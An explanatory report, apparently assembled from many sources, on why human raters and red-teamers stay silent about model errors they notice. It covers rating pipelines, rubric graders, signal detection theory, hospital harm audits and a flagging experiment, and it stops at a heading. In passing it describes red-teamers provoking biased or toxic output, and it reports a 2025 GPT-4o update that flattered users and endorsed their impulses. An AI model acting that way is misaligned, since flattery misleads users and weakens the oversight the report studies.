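# Why human raters and red-teamers fail to report model errors they notice

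## What raters and red-teamers do, and how their judgements are used

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Gemini pay people to judge what the models write. Raters compare, score or correct a model's answers. Red-teamers try to make a model fail so its developer can fix the failure. The developer uses these judgements to train the model further, measure how good it is, and help decide whether to release it.

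All of this assumes that people report the errors they notice. Sometimes they don't, and a bad answer then looks like a good one in the developer's data.

### The tasks

In the classic task, a rater sees a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and two responses, and picks the better one. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a firm that supplies raters to Google, for a Guardian investigation. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One worker described comparing responses in this way and also rating them for breaches of the project's guidelines. She also scored answers for factuality (whether they were true) and groundedness (whether they cited accurate sources). Sometimes her job was to stump the model.

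Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Response 1 is long, warm and well organised, and says the two drugs are safe together. Response 2 says bluntly, in two sentences, that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and that the user should ask a pharmacist for something else. The rater should choose Response 2, but one who knows nothing about warfarin may well pick Response 1.

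Other raters correct answers or supply the content themselves. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer at GlobalLogic, told Bansal that her task one day was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in.

A newer task is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt, usually with a weight on each. A worker using the pseudonym Katya describes the job in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". She joined several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours.

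Red-teamers deliberately try to get bad answers from a model. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes workers who write provocative prompts to draw out biased, inaccurate, invented or toxic content. One former worker on the platform Outlier had to stay on a single task until the AI "broke". Besides vendors' contractors, developers also use their own staff and outside specialists, especially before they release a major new model.

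### From the worker's screen to the model

Raters rarely work for the company whose model they rate. AI companies buy the work from vendors, outside firms that recruit and manage raters, and some vendors subcontract it. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employs some of Google's raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The 160 US workers in their survey named 28 different vendors. Information gets lost between the AI company and the rater. Katya's managers referred to the AI company only as "the client", and she never learned what her project was for.

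AI companies publish little about what happens to a judgement after the worker submits it, but NVIDIA is an exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. The researchers took real user prompts and generated two answers to each from different models. One vendor, Scale AI, handled the rating of general, scientific and coding prompts, and another, Translated, handled prompts in languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five raters independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to +3 (Response 2 much better), with no zero, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also choose "Neither response is valid".

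The researchers then reduced each set of ratings to one number. They kept the three ratings that agreed most with each other, discarded the pair of answers if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. In the warfarin example, three annotators might prefer the long, warm answer and rate the pair −2, −2 and −1, while a fourth, who is a nurse, gives +3. The nurse's rating is dropped as an outlier, the other three average −1.67, and the dataset records −2, meaning that the dangerous answer is better. If both answers had been wrong and the nurse had chosen "Neither response is valid", that single mark would have removed the whole pair. In both cases the nurse reported a problem, but the final data contains no trace of the error.

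The filter is a reasonable defence against careless raters, but it relies only on distance from the majority, so it also catches a lone expert who disagrees.

The comparisons that are kept are used to train a reward model, a second model that outputs only a score for an answer. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), OpenAI trained one for its 2022 InstructGPT model using the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). This chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices.

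The reward model can then rate answers in place of the people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, in which the chatbot writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. These signals come from several sources, including human comparisons and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

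Companies also use ratings to measure how well their systems work. Google told Bansal that its raters' scores help with this but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The scores can still have an indirect effect if they lead a company to release one version of a model instead of another. When OpenAI decides whether to launch a model, it considers test scores, hands-on sessions with internal experts, red-teaming for the riskier releases, and a trial with a small number of users.

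Vendors and AI companies also check the raters. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveys the usual methods. A gold task has an answer fixed in advance, and a rater's accuracy on gold tasks is used to estimate their accuracy on the rest. Double rating means giving the same item to two or more people; at GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed had to reach a consensus in a meeting. An agreement score measures how often raters agree. Cohen's kappa, a common one, corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The NVIDIA dataset scores 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the removal of outliers and disputed pairs. Klie and colleagues stress that agreement is not the same as accuracy. For example, three raters who know nothing about warfarin can all agree on a wrong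 answer about it.

### Who does the work in 2026

Nobody has a reliable count of the workers behind the big models. AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimated "likely tens of thousands" in 2025, which now looks like a minimum. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, alone pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages more than $130 per contractor per day.

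Mercor began as a recruitment platform for engineers and changed course when AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. Like Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, it now places coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists with AI companies. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for this work. Those rates are at the top of the market, while the median wage in the 2025 survey of US data workers was $15 an hour. The survey's organisers recruited through social media and workers' networks, so the figure may not hold for the whole workforce, but the gap is far too wide for sampling to explain.

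Generalist raters are still employed. GlobalLogic had 25 better-paid "super raters" working on Google's products in 2023, and later almost 2,000. Workers estimated that layoffs had reduced the combined number of super raters and generalists to roughly 1,500 by September 2025.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, writes a summary of what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. The dashboard shows no usernames, and OpenAI filters the conversations for personal details, though it acknowledges that some get through. Contractors must escalate any task "with potential safety concerns", according to an instruction guide that Cox saw, so they have a formal route for at least some kinds of report. Anthropic confirmed to Cox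 that it also uses human review, and Meta told Fortune (2025) that it works with contractors to improve its training data.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that the contractors on OpenAI's projects may number ten thousand or more, some of them hired through Mercor. A second layer of contractors reviews the work of the first, partly to catch people who use chatbots to do their tasks.

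### What automated graders do now

Machines now do much of the scoring, which is why so many professionals write rubrics. According to 凤凰网, developers had begun to worry that chatbots trained on people's ratings were very good at sounding clever but still too unreliable to be much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. So the companies set out to create tests for everything else, and paid professionals to define what makes a good financial analysis or piece of advertising copy.

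A rubric carries more information than a choice between two answers. The choice collapses every consideration into one verdict, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so it does not show which part of an answer is wrong. A rubric for the warfarin question might give six points for a warning about bleeding, three for sending the user to a pharmacist or doctor, and one for clear language. A grading model checks each item and adds up the points for those the answer meets. Response 1 gets one point out of ten, for clear language, and no credit for its charm. If the person who wrote the rubric forgot to include bleeding, the omission affects the score of every answer the model gives to that question.

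The choice of grader also affects the results of training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on medical questions, using the same rubrics but five different models as graders. They then tested the copies on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The model scored 0.257 before this training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the grader. The difference between the best and worst graders was slightly larger than the gain from training with the worst one. One of the five graders, GPT-4o-mini, also marked the HealthBench answers. In the method they built on, a model also drafts the rubrics from a reference answer.

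People still do the final check. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, annotators with legal training wrote the rubrics. Software then scored the candidate answers and paired better ones with worse ones, and an annotator checked each pair. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the annotator and the software agreed. An annotator who spots a mistake in the software's ranking can therefore get the pair thrown out, which keeps a bad label out of the test but also means that the mistake never becomes a test item.

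### Four steps between an error and its repair

Before anyone can fix the warfarin answer, someone has to see it, notice that it is wrong and report it. The report can be a flag (a mark in the task), a remark in a comment box, a message to a supervisor or a formal complaint. Somebody with power over the data, the model or the launch then has to act on it.

The answer can go uncorrected at any of these points. Most of what a chatbot writes never reaches a rater. A rater who sees the warfarin answer may sincerely prefer it because it is clear and kind. Another knows or half remembers the bleeding risk but picks Response 1 anyway, because looking it up would take longer than the task allows. The nurse marks the answer as wrong, but a filter discards the rating.

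Something similar to the nurse's case happened at OpenAI in April 2025. Before an update to the model GPT-4o, some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The people in charge knew this, but they launched the update because its test scores were good and users in the trial liked it. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and later called the launch "the wrong call". The testers had reported the problem, though not precisely, and the company failed to respond adequately.

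The rest of this report covers failures at the third step, reporting, where people notice or suspect an error but stay silent. Failures at the other steps are easy to mistake for these. If the warfarin answer has no flag, a developer cannot tell from the data whether the rater never saw it, believed it, kept quiet about it, or flagged it and had the flag removed by a filter. These failures need largely different remedies. For example, a course on drug interactions would help a rater who believed the answer, but not one who already knew it was wrong.

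## The difference between noticing an error and reporting it

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each rate an answer that wrongly calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin, and none of them flags it. Ana knows nothing about either drug and believes what she reads. Ben half remembers a warning about painkillers and blood thinners, but he isn't sure it covered ibuprofen, and the answer sounds confident. Carla is a nurse and knows the answer is dangerous, but every flag needs a written explanation and she is already behind. The developer receives only an unflagged rating from each of them.

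In Ana's case the error is unnoticed, because she never thought during the task that anything was wrong. In Ben's case it is doubted, because he suspected an error but didn't trust the suspicion enough to report it. In Carla's case it is withheld, because she recognised the error and said nothing. Only Ben and Carla count as silent, since Ana had nothing to report.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work of overseeing an AI system into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means having the right information, spotting what matters in it and interpreting it correctly. Intervention can be as small as flagging a case. Whether someone intervenes depends on their authority, skill and willingness, and on the effort, expense and reputational harm involved. Ana failed at monitoring and Carla at intervention. Ben noticed the clue but couldn't interpret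 it confidently.

### Hard cases

Some raters are harder to classify. One rater might learn that every error she finds means ten minutes of unpaid writing, so she stops looking things up and passes the warfarin answer without suspecting a mistake. By the definition above, the error is unnoticed, because she can't withhold what she doesn't know. But her motive is the same as Carla's, and an easier way to flag errors might help them both. If something about this answer had bothered her and she had chosen not to look it up, the error would count as doubted.

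Her case shows that noticing an error and reporting it aren't fully independent. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the things that affect how people interpret what they see. A rater who dreads the paperwork may therefore notice fewer errors as well as report fewer.

A rater who notices an error may give the answer a low score without saying why. Whether that counts as reporting the error depends on what the score measures. A low factuality score indicates that something in the answer is false, though not which sentence, while a low score for overall quality might only mean that the answer was dull. Either score may still push the model's training in the right direction, but the rater hasn't said what the error is.

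A rater told to judge only tone may know that a medical claim is false but not report it because accuracy is outside his task. That error is also withheld, though he did nothing wrong, because "withheld" means only that a rater noticed an error and didn't report it.

Finally, a rater may suspect an error in a correct answer. If she keeps quiet, the same hesitation that hides real errors has prevented a false alarm. Counting unreported errors is therefore not enough to judge a rater.

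### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no decisions from ambiguous evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowling person, who may be angry or merely concentrating. If angry people scowl harder on average but the two groups overlap, no cut-off for scowl intensity will sort every face correctly.

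A rater forms an impression of how wrong each model answer looks, perhaps from an odd dose or a citation that seems invented. Wrong answers look worse on average, but some correct answers look strange and some wrong ones look fine. The rater flags an answer when the impression is strong enough. Flagging a wrong answer is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. Leaving a wrong answer unflagged is a miss, and leaving a correct one unflagged is a correct rejection.

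Two separate things determine how often each result occurs. Sensitivity is how well the rater can tell wrong answers from correct ones. The criterion is how strong the impression must be before the rater flags, which makes it the rater's reporting threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about −1 for 16% and about −2 for 2%. A d′ of 0 means the rater flags correct answers as often as wrong ones.

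Suppose Ana, Ben and a colleague called Dana each rate 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones:

| Rater | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 84 | 16 | about 2 |
| Ben | 50 | 2 | about 2 |
| Ana | 50 | 16 | about 1 |

Ana and Ben both miss half the errors, so a developer who counted only misses would treat them alike. But Ben can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as Dana can, and he flags less because he requires stronger evidence. Ana flags correct answers as often as Dana does, so she is willing to flag, but she can't see what is wrong with many of the bad answers. Training might help Ana, and a lower threshold for flagging would help Ben.

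*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. One reason to do so is that an AI system can change a person's threshold without visibly changing overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that a system's recommended answer affects how much evidence people consider sufficient. With systems designed to help people test hypotheses, the threshold stayed close to its level without AI.

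The theory uses only the responses people give, so it can't show what they privately think. Carla, who is sure of many errors and reports only some, could produce the same numbers as Ben, who is unsure. If she never flags anything, the measures can't be calculated, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* ran into this problem with volunteers who judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and had to use averages because the measures couldn't be computed for individual volunteers.

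### When a flag is worth making

The standard view, given in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), is that how sure a rater should be before flagging an error depends on how good or bad each possible outcome would be. A simple version of this view is enough to show how a rater can notice an error and not report it.

Let p be the probability, in the rater's own judgement, that the answer is wrong. A correct flag is worth b to the rater and a wrong flag costs f. Flagging takes effort c either way, and silence pays nothing. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For a flag, that comes to

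p × b − (1 − p) × f − c

The rater gains by flagging only if this is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (b + f) > c + f, and so

p > (c + f) / (b + f)

If b and f are both 1 and flagging takes no effort, the threshold is 0.5, so a rater flags any answer that is more likely wrong than right. With c at 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.8, and Ben, who puts the chance of an error in the warfarin answer at 60%, no longer flags it. With c at 1.2, the threshold is 1.1, which is higher than any probability, so Carla doesn't report the error even though she is certain of it.

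The benefit b is what the rater gains. A flag on the warfarin answer could save someone's life, but if the vendor pays the same with or without the flag, the rater may gain little more than the satisfaction of doing the job properly.

Effort and the penalty for a wrong flag both raise the threshold for reporting, but they deter different people. If flagging takes no effort and the penalty for a wrong flag is 4 instead of 1, the threshold is again 0.8. Raising the penalty to 99 moves the threshold to 0.99, yet Carla would still report the error because she is certain she's right. Penalties for wrong flags therefore mostly stop people from reporting errors they doubt. The threshold reaches 1 only when the effort of flagging, c, is at least as large as the benefit of a correct flag, b. Someone who is certain will then stay silent, either because flagging takes too much work or because supervisors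 dislike even correct flags, which lowers b and can push it below zero.

Staying silent about a real error often carries a penalty, contrary to the earlier assumption. A rater who passes a wrong answer on a gold task loses accuracy points, and some raters would feel guilty about letting a dangerous answer through. If the penalty is s, the threshold becomes (c + f) / (b + f + s). With c still at 1.2 and s at 1, the threshold falls from 1.1 to about 0.73, and Carla now flags the answer.

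The rule also implies that as models improve, a rater may let through errors she used to report, even if her perception and standards stay the same. Suppose a certain kind of odd-looking dose appears five times as often in wrong answers as in correct ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, an answer with such a dose has an 83% chance of being wrong. If only one answer in twenty is wrong, the chance is 21%. A rater with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the dose in the weaker model's answer and pass it in the stronger model's, and she would be reasoning correctly both times.

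Raters don't consciously do this calculation. People also tend to feel losses more sharply than gains, as Lynn and colleagues note in their account of prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices. If a wrong flag hurts twice as much as a correct one pleases, the threshold for reporting is 0.67 instead of 0.5, assuming that reporting takes no effort. The formula is more useful for predicting whether a change in the job will make people report more or fewer errors than for predicting how many they will report.

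### The argument that silence is real

So far this only shows that silence could happen. The argument that it does happen has three premises:

1. Raters meet errors.
2. They notice some of them.
3. They report fewer than they notice.

Developers pay for ratings largely because models make mistakes, and raters and testers notice at least some of those mistakes. Some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about GPT-4o before its 2025 update. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people caught many planted errors but made fewer corrections when each one took extra work.

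The dispute is about the third premise. Beck and colleagues' result fits it well, but it also fits the explanation that raters stop looking for errors because finding one means more work. Anyone testing the premise would also have to count reports as raters enter them, before a filter can remove any.

Flags alone don't show whether raters missed an error or noticed it and didn't report it. Even if raters sometimes stay silent, they may never have noticed most of the unreported errors. Suppose a developer knows of 100 errors and has flags for 27 of them. If raters noticed 30 errors and reported 90% of those, then 70 went unnoticed and only three were noticed but not reported. If they noticed 90 and reported 30% of those, then 63 were noticed but not reported.

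The sceptic has good reason to favour the explanation that the 70 errors went unnoticed. Gaube and colleagues point out that people struggle to stay attentive during long periods of passive monitoring, and that an AI system's explanations don't guarantee that people understand its output. Rating is more active than passive monitoring, but a rater without the right expertise can read the warfarin answer carefully and still miss the error.

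Seeding errors would help settle the matter, because a developer that plants them knows how many there were to find. If it also mixes in correct answers, it can measure false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses this approach on language models that check other AI systems' work. One of its hypotheses is that a longer account of the steps taken makes the checker more gullible, which would lower d′. A rival hypothesis is that it makes the checker more suspicious, so that it rejects more correct work without necessarily becoming worse at telling right from wrong. The same method would distinguish Ana from Ben, but not Ben from Carla. Raters who suspect that a task is a test may also report more than they normally would.

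Researchers could also interview raters afterwards and ask what they had noticed. But "Did you notice it?" is a yes-or-no question, so the answer depends on the rater's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of how people miss things in plain view, explains that this criterion can shift with the payoffs. A rater might claim to have noticed an error to look competent, or deny it to avoid admitting they let it pass. Memory also fades, so an interview the same afternoon is more reliable than one a year later.

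The most direct test is for the researcher to ask again about possible errors right after the rating, with the answer off the screen, and to promise that the reply won't affect pay or standing. It would be better to ask for a probability than for a yes or no. If reporting takes no effort and wrong flags carry no penalty, the threshold in the formula drops to zero, and a rater may as well say yes to everything. Ana might put the chance of an error at 5%, Ben at 60% and Carla at 99%, which would finally tell them apart. The researcher should ask the same question about correct answers, to find out whether a rater who says 60% says it about everything.

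### What hospitals found

Hospitals have a similar problem, and auditors have measured part of it. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has twice checked hospitals' records of patient harm against an independent count.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) examined a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians then reviewed 420 cases in detail. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The Office asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event, and got answers for 293.

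All 189 hospitals that replied had an incident reporting system. The systems had captured 40 of the events, or 14%. The missing events included four deaths from excessive bleeding after patients had received blood-thinning medication.

Administrators then explained why staff hadn't reported the rest. They said staff hadn't seen 62% of all events as reportable, for instance because no mistake was apparent, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened all the time. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed somebody else would file the report. If staff had reported this second group, the share captured would have risen from 14% to 38%.

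Managers gave these explanations about two years after the events, and the auditors didn't ask the nurses and doctors involved what they had noticed. The figures therefore measure how much harm went unrecorded, but give only weak evidence of how often staff noticed harm and didn't report it. The 25% are the events staff are most likely to have noticed and not reported, but they may have missed some of them.

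The second audit, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, came out in July 2025. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), describes the design. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and hospitals responded about 266 of them. Of those 266, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, the headline figure. The auditors couldn't tell what had happened to the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

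The second audit's figure of 35%, up from 14% in the first, also includes events that hospitals had found through other surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring systems flagged 40%. Neither method requires bedside staff to file a report. Hospitals may have become better at searching for harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it.

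The hospitals' reasons were again mostly about what counts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* gives the breakdown as a share of the missed events:

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease | 20% |
| Not standard practice to capture it | 16% |
| The hospital should have captured it | 8% |
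| Harm attributed to the period after discharge | 4% |

Fierce Healthcare gives 18% for "not standard practice", while TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* agrees with Becker's on 16%.

The hospitals themselves said they should have captured only 8% of the missed events in this table, which gives the sceptic some support. But staff can see an event without considering it harm. A nurse who treats a patient for a drug's side effect knows that the side effect occurred but regards it as part of normal care, much as a rater might notice an invented citation and think that chatbots just do that. In the 2012 audit, staff reported every patient fall in the sample, a frequent subject of hospital safety training, but only one of 17 events related to catheters. The definition of a reportable event seems to have mattered at least as much as how visible the event was.

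Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) interprets the reasons given in 2025 as signs of futility more than fear, saying that people had learned reporting wasn't worth the effort. That may be true, but the answers can't establish it, because someone who kept quiet out of fear could also safely say that the event hadn't seemed reportable.

RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that the auditors' count of harm includes bad outcomes of standard care, such as lethargy in a patient who took opioids for a broken ankle. The auditors say that harm doesn't always involve a mistake, and judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the 2018 events. Some of the missing reports would therefore not have described an error. A wrong answer about warfarin is more clearly an error than most of the events in these audits.

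The companion memo contains a small but cleaner test of the third premise. Of the 94 events that hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside bodies, but they reported only five. The hospitals had noticed the other ten, because the events were in their own systems. When the auditors followed up on infections missing from a federal tracking system, hospitals either wrongly believed that the cases didn't meet the criteria or couldn't tell whether anyone had reported them.

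Fifteen events is a tiny sample, and these were failures by organisations, not by individual nurses. But the HHS Office of Inspector General found the same pattern in nursing homes in 2025. According to its *Adverse Events*, the homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that left residents with major injuries and put them in hospital. It's hard to believe that nobody at the homes had noticed these falls.

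## The effort, time and pay a report costs

Carla let the dangerous warfarin answer pass because flagging it meant extra writing. Survey respondents do much the same thing, which researchers call motivated misreporting.

### Motivated misreporting in surveys

*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) defines misreporting as deliberately giving inaccurate or false answers to reduce the burden of a survey. It often happens with filter questions, which determine whether a person gets further questions. In one of the paper's examples, people who answer no to "Have you ever held a part-time job?" skip questions about the dates, weekly hours and industry of their most recent one.

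A survey can ask follow-up questions right after each yes to a filter question, which researchers call the interleafed format. After a few rounds, people learn that a yes means more work. In the grouped format, all the filter questions come first, so people don't learn this until it's too late to avoid the follow-ups.

Bach and colleagues compared the grouped and interleafed formats in surveys that had randomly assigned people to one or the other. One was a Dutch online survey with 13 filter questions about recent purchases, such as groceries and cinema tickets. People said yes to about 43% of the filters in the grouped format and 37% in the interleafed one, a difference of roughly one question per person. The difference was about the same in a second Dutch wave and a German telephone survey. In a US face-to-face survey, it was only half a question and could have been chance. People may be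 more honest when the interviewer is in the room.

Fewer yeses don't prove that anyone lied. Early experiments asked about mental health, which people might avoid discussing out of embarrassment. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (2011) describes an experiment on mostly harmless topics, where the gap generally still appeared. The gap grew with the number of filters and was larger when the follow-ups were harder, as you would expect if people were avoiding work.

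Another possibility is that people like to say yes, and the grouped format gives them more chances to do it. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) tested this by checking answers from a telephone survey against administrative records. It found strong support for motivated misreporting, though not in every case, and less support for the habit of agreeing. The 2011 experiment had found that grouping the filters did not make answers more accurate.

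Bach and colleagues estimated how likely each person had been to respond to the survey. The most reluctant quarter weren't clearly worse than the quarter most likely to respond. If raters are similar to these respondents, hiring more willing ones won't solve the problem.

### How it differs from carelessness and fraud

A careless rater doesn't read properly, so she passes some wrong answers and flags some correct ones. Carla reads properly, and her false ratings are all ones that save her work. A careless rater who always clicks "correct" would produce the same data as Carla until the developer required an explanation for "correct" ratings instead. Carla would then have a reason to change her ratings, but the careless rater might not notice the new requirement.

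Fraud means getting paid by pretending to have done the work or to have qualifications one lacks. A contractor who secretly has a chatbot do the rating is a clear case. Carla's case is less clear, because she does the reading and judging herself and then gives a false answer, though the vendor pays her for that answer too. But if she were fired, the developer would lose a nurse who can spot dangerous advice, while a quicker way to flag it might be enough to get her to report it.

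The surveys show that even a small amount of extra work can lead people to give false answers, but this may not apply to rating. People generally know whether they have had a part-time job, so someone who falsely says no is usually withholding something. Raters often don't know whether an answer is wrong, and the surveys don't show how often they have noticed an error they could withhold.

Labelling tasks share some of the quirks of surveys. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which splitting a task about offensive tweets over two screens changed the labels people gave. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that people became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as a task went on. Avoiding work could explain that, but so could fatigue or getting used to nasty language. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered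 Data Collection for Machine Learning*, list motivated misreporting among survey problems but leave open whether labels have the same problems.

### An experiment with emissions tables

Beck and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, with 2,784 people in the US recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure attributed to an AI, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct.

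The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves, which let them choose which ones were wrong and how. They based the errors on mistakes language models had made in earlier work. Experts had already established the right values, so nobody had to argue about which were correct.

The researchers varied three things at random:

- **Extra work:** half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
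- **First impressions:** the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Bonus:** half the participants learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would get an extra £0.75. The basic payment was £1.95.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables because the first three were part of the manipulation. The figure was wrong in four of those seven tables and correct in three. Accepting a wrong figure counted as undercorrection, and rejecting a correct one counted as overcorrection.

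Participants who had to type in the right value flagged fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer correct ones. On balance this slightly helped their scores. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% in the group that only had to mark errors. Over seven tables, that difference is about one extra correct judgement for every seven people.

Even that may overstate the benefit. A regression that adjusted for factors such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task again showed fewer flags in total and fewer mistaken ones, but no difference in accuracy. Beck and colleagues call the avoidance of work "a weak tendency".

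### Why people flagged less

The extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for reporting errors, which reduces correct and mistaken flags alike. If people had instead become worse at detecting errors, they would also have let more through, but they would have had no reason to make fewer mistaken flags and might well have made more.

Accuracy didn't fall from 66%, which suggests that the drop in flags of both kinds didn't come mainly from people accepting figures without checking the tables. Some may have done so after learning that a flag meant typing. But accepting all seven figures unchecked would give only three right answers, or 43%, so accuracy should have fallen closer to 43% the more often people did this. The effect is so small that people could still have left a few tables unchecked.

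The typing may also have worked as a check. A participant who is about to reject 533 has to look for the right number, and may find that 533 is correct. That would explain the drop in mistaken flags even if participants weren't reluctant to report. It wouldn't explain why people let more wrong figures through, unless some of them suspected an error, couldn't work out the right value and gave up.

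This last group matters a lot for rating chatbots because it's often much easier to see that an answer is wrong than to write a correct one. Ben suspects the warfarin answer is wrong but couldn't say what a patient should take instead. If the flag requires a corrected answer, he has to do research or keep quiet. The requirement adds less work for Carla, who already knows the correct answer.

Nobody asked the participants what they privately thought, so the experiment can't show how many were in Ben's position and how many in Carla's. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter present the same experiment as an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. That bias may explain why both groups accepted so many wrong figures, but it can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, since both saw figures attributed to an AI.

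Accuracy scores can mislead a developer when errors are rare, because a requirement that discourages flags can raise measured accuracy while more errors get through. In this experiment, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so someone who never flagged anything would have scored below 50%. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, the same person would score 95%.

### Which errors people caught

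The kind of error affected the share participants caught far more than the typing did. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like a slip or an invention, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures that appeared in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

They did even worse on a table from BlackBerry, where only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct figure. To see that it was correct, they had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

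These results favour the view that most unreported errors go unnoticed. The participants had the rules at the bottom of every screen and still missed more than two thirds of the errors that depended on them, and no change to the flag button would have helped them notice those errors.

Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, they asked a separate pool of people six questions about AI and automation, and 1,230 of them later did the tables. Those who were more sceptical of AI flagged more figures, caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. People who liked AI accepted more wrong figures.

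The researchers assigned the typing requirement at random but couldn't do that with attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results, such as knowing more about how AI goes wrong. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who liked AI, which suggests that a developer who recruits raters without asking about their attitudes will get fairly trusting ones. Beck and colleagues also worry about AI researchers evaluating their own systems, since these researchers probably like AI more than most people do.

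The first three figures had no clear effect. This is a little surprising, because someone who has just seen three errors in a row has good reason to suspect the fourth figure. People may have judged each table separately, or they may have already held firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change.

### Paying for accuracy

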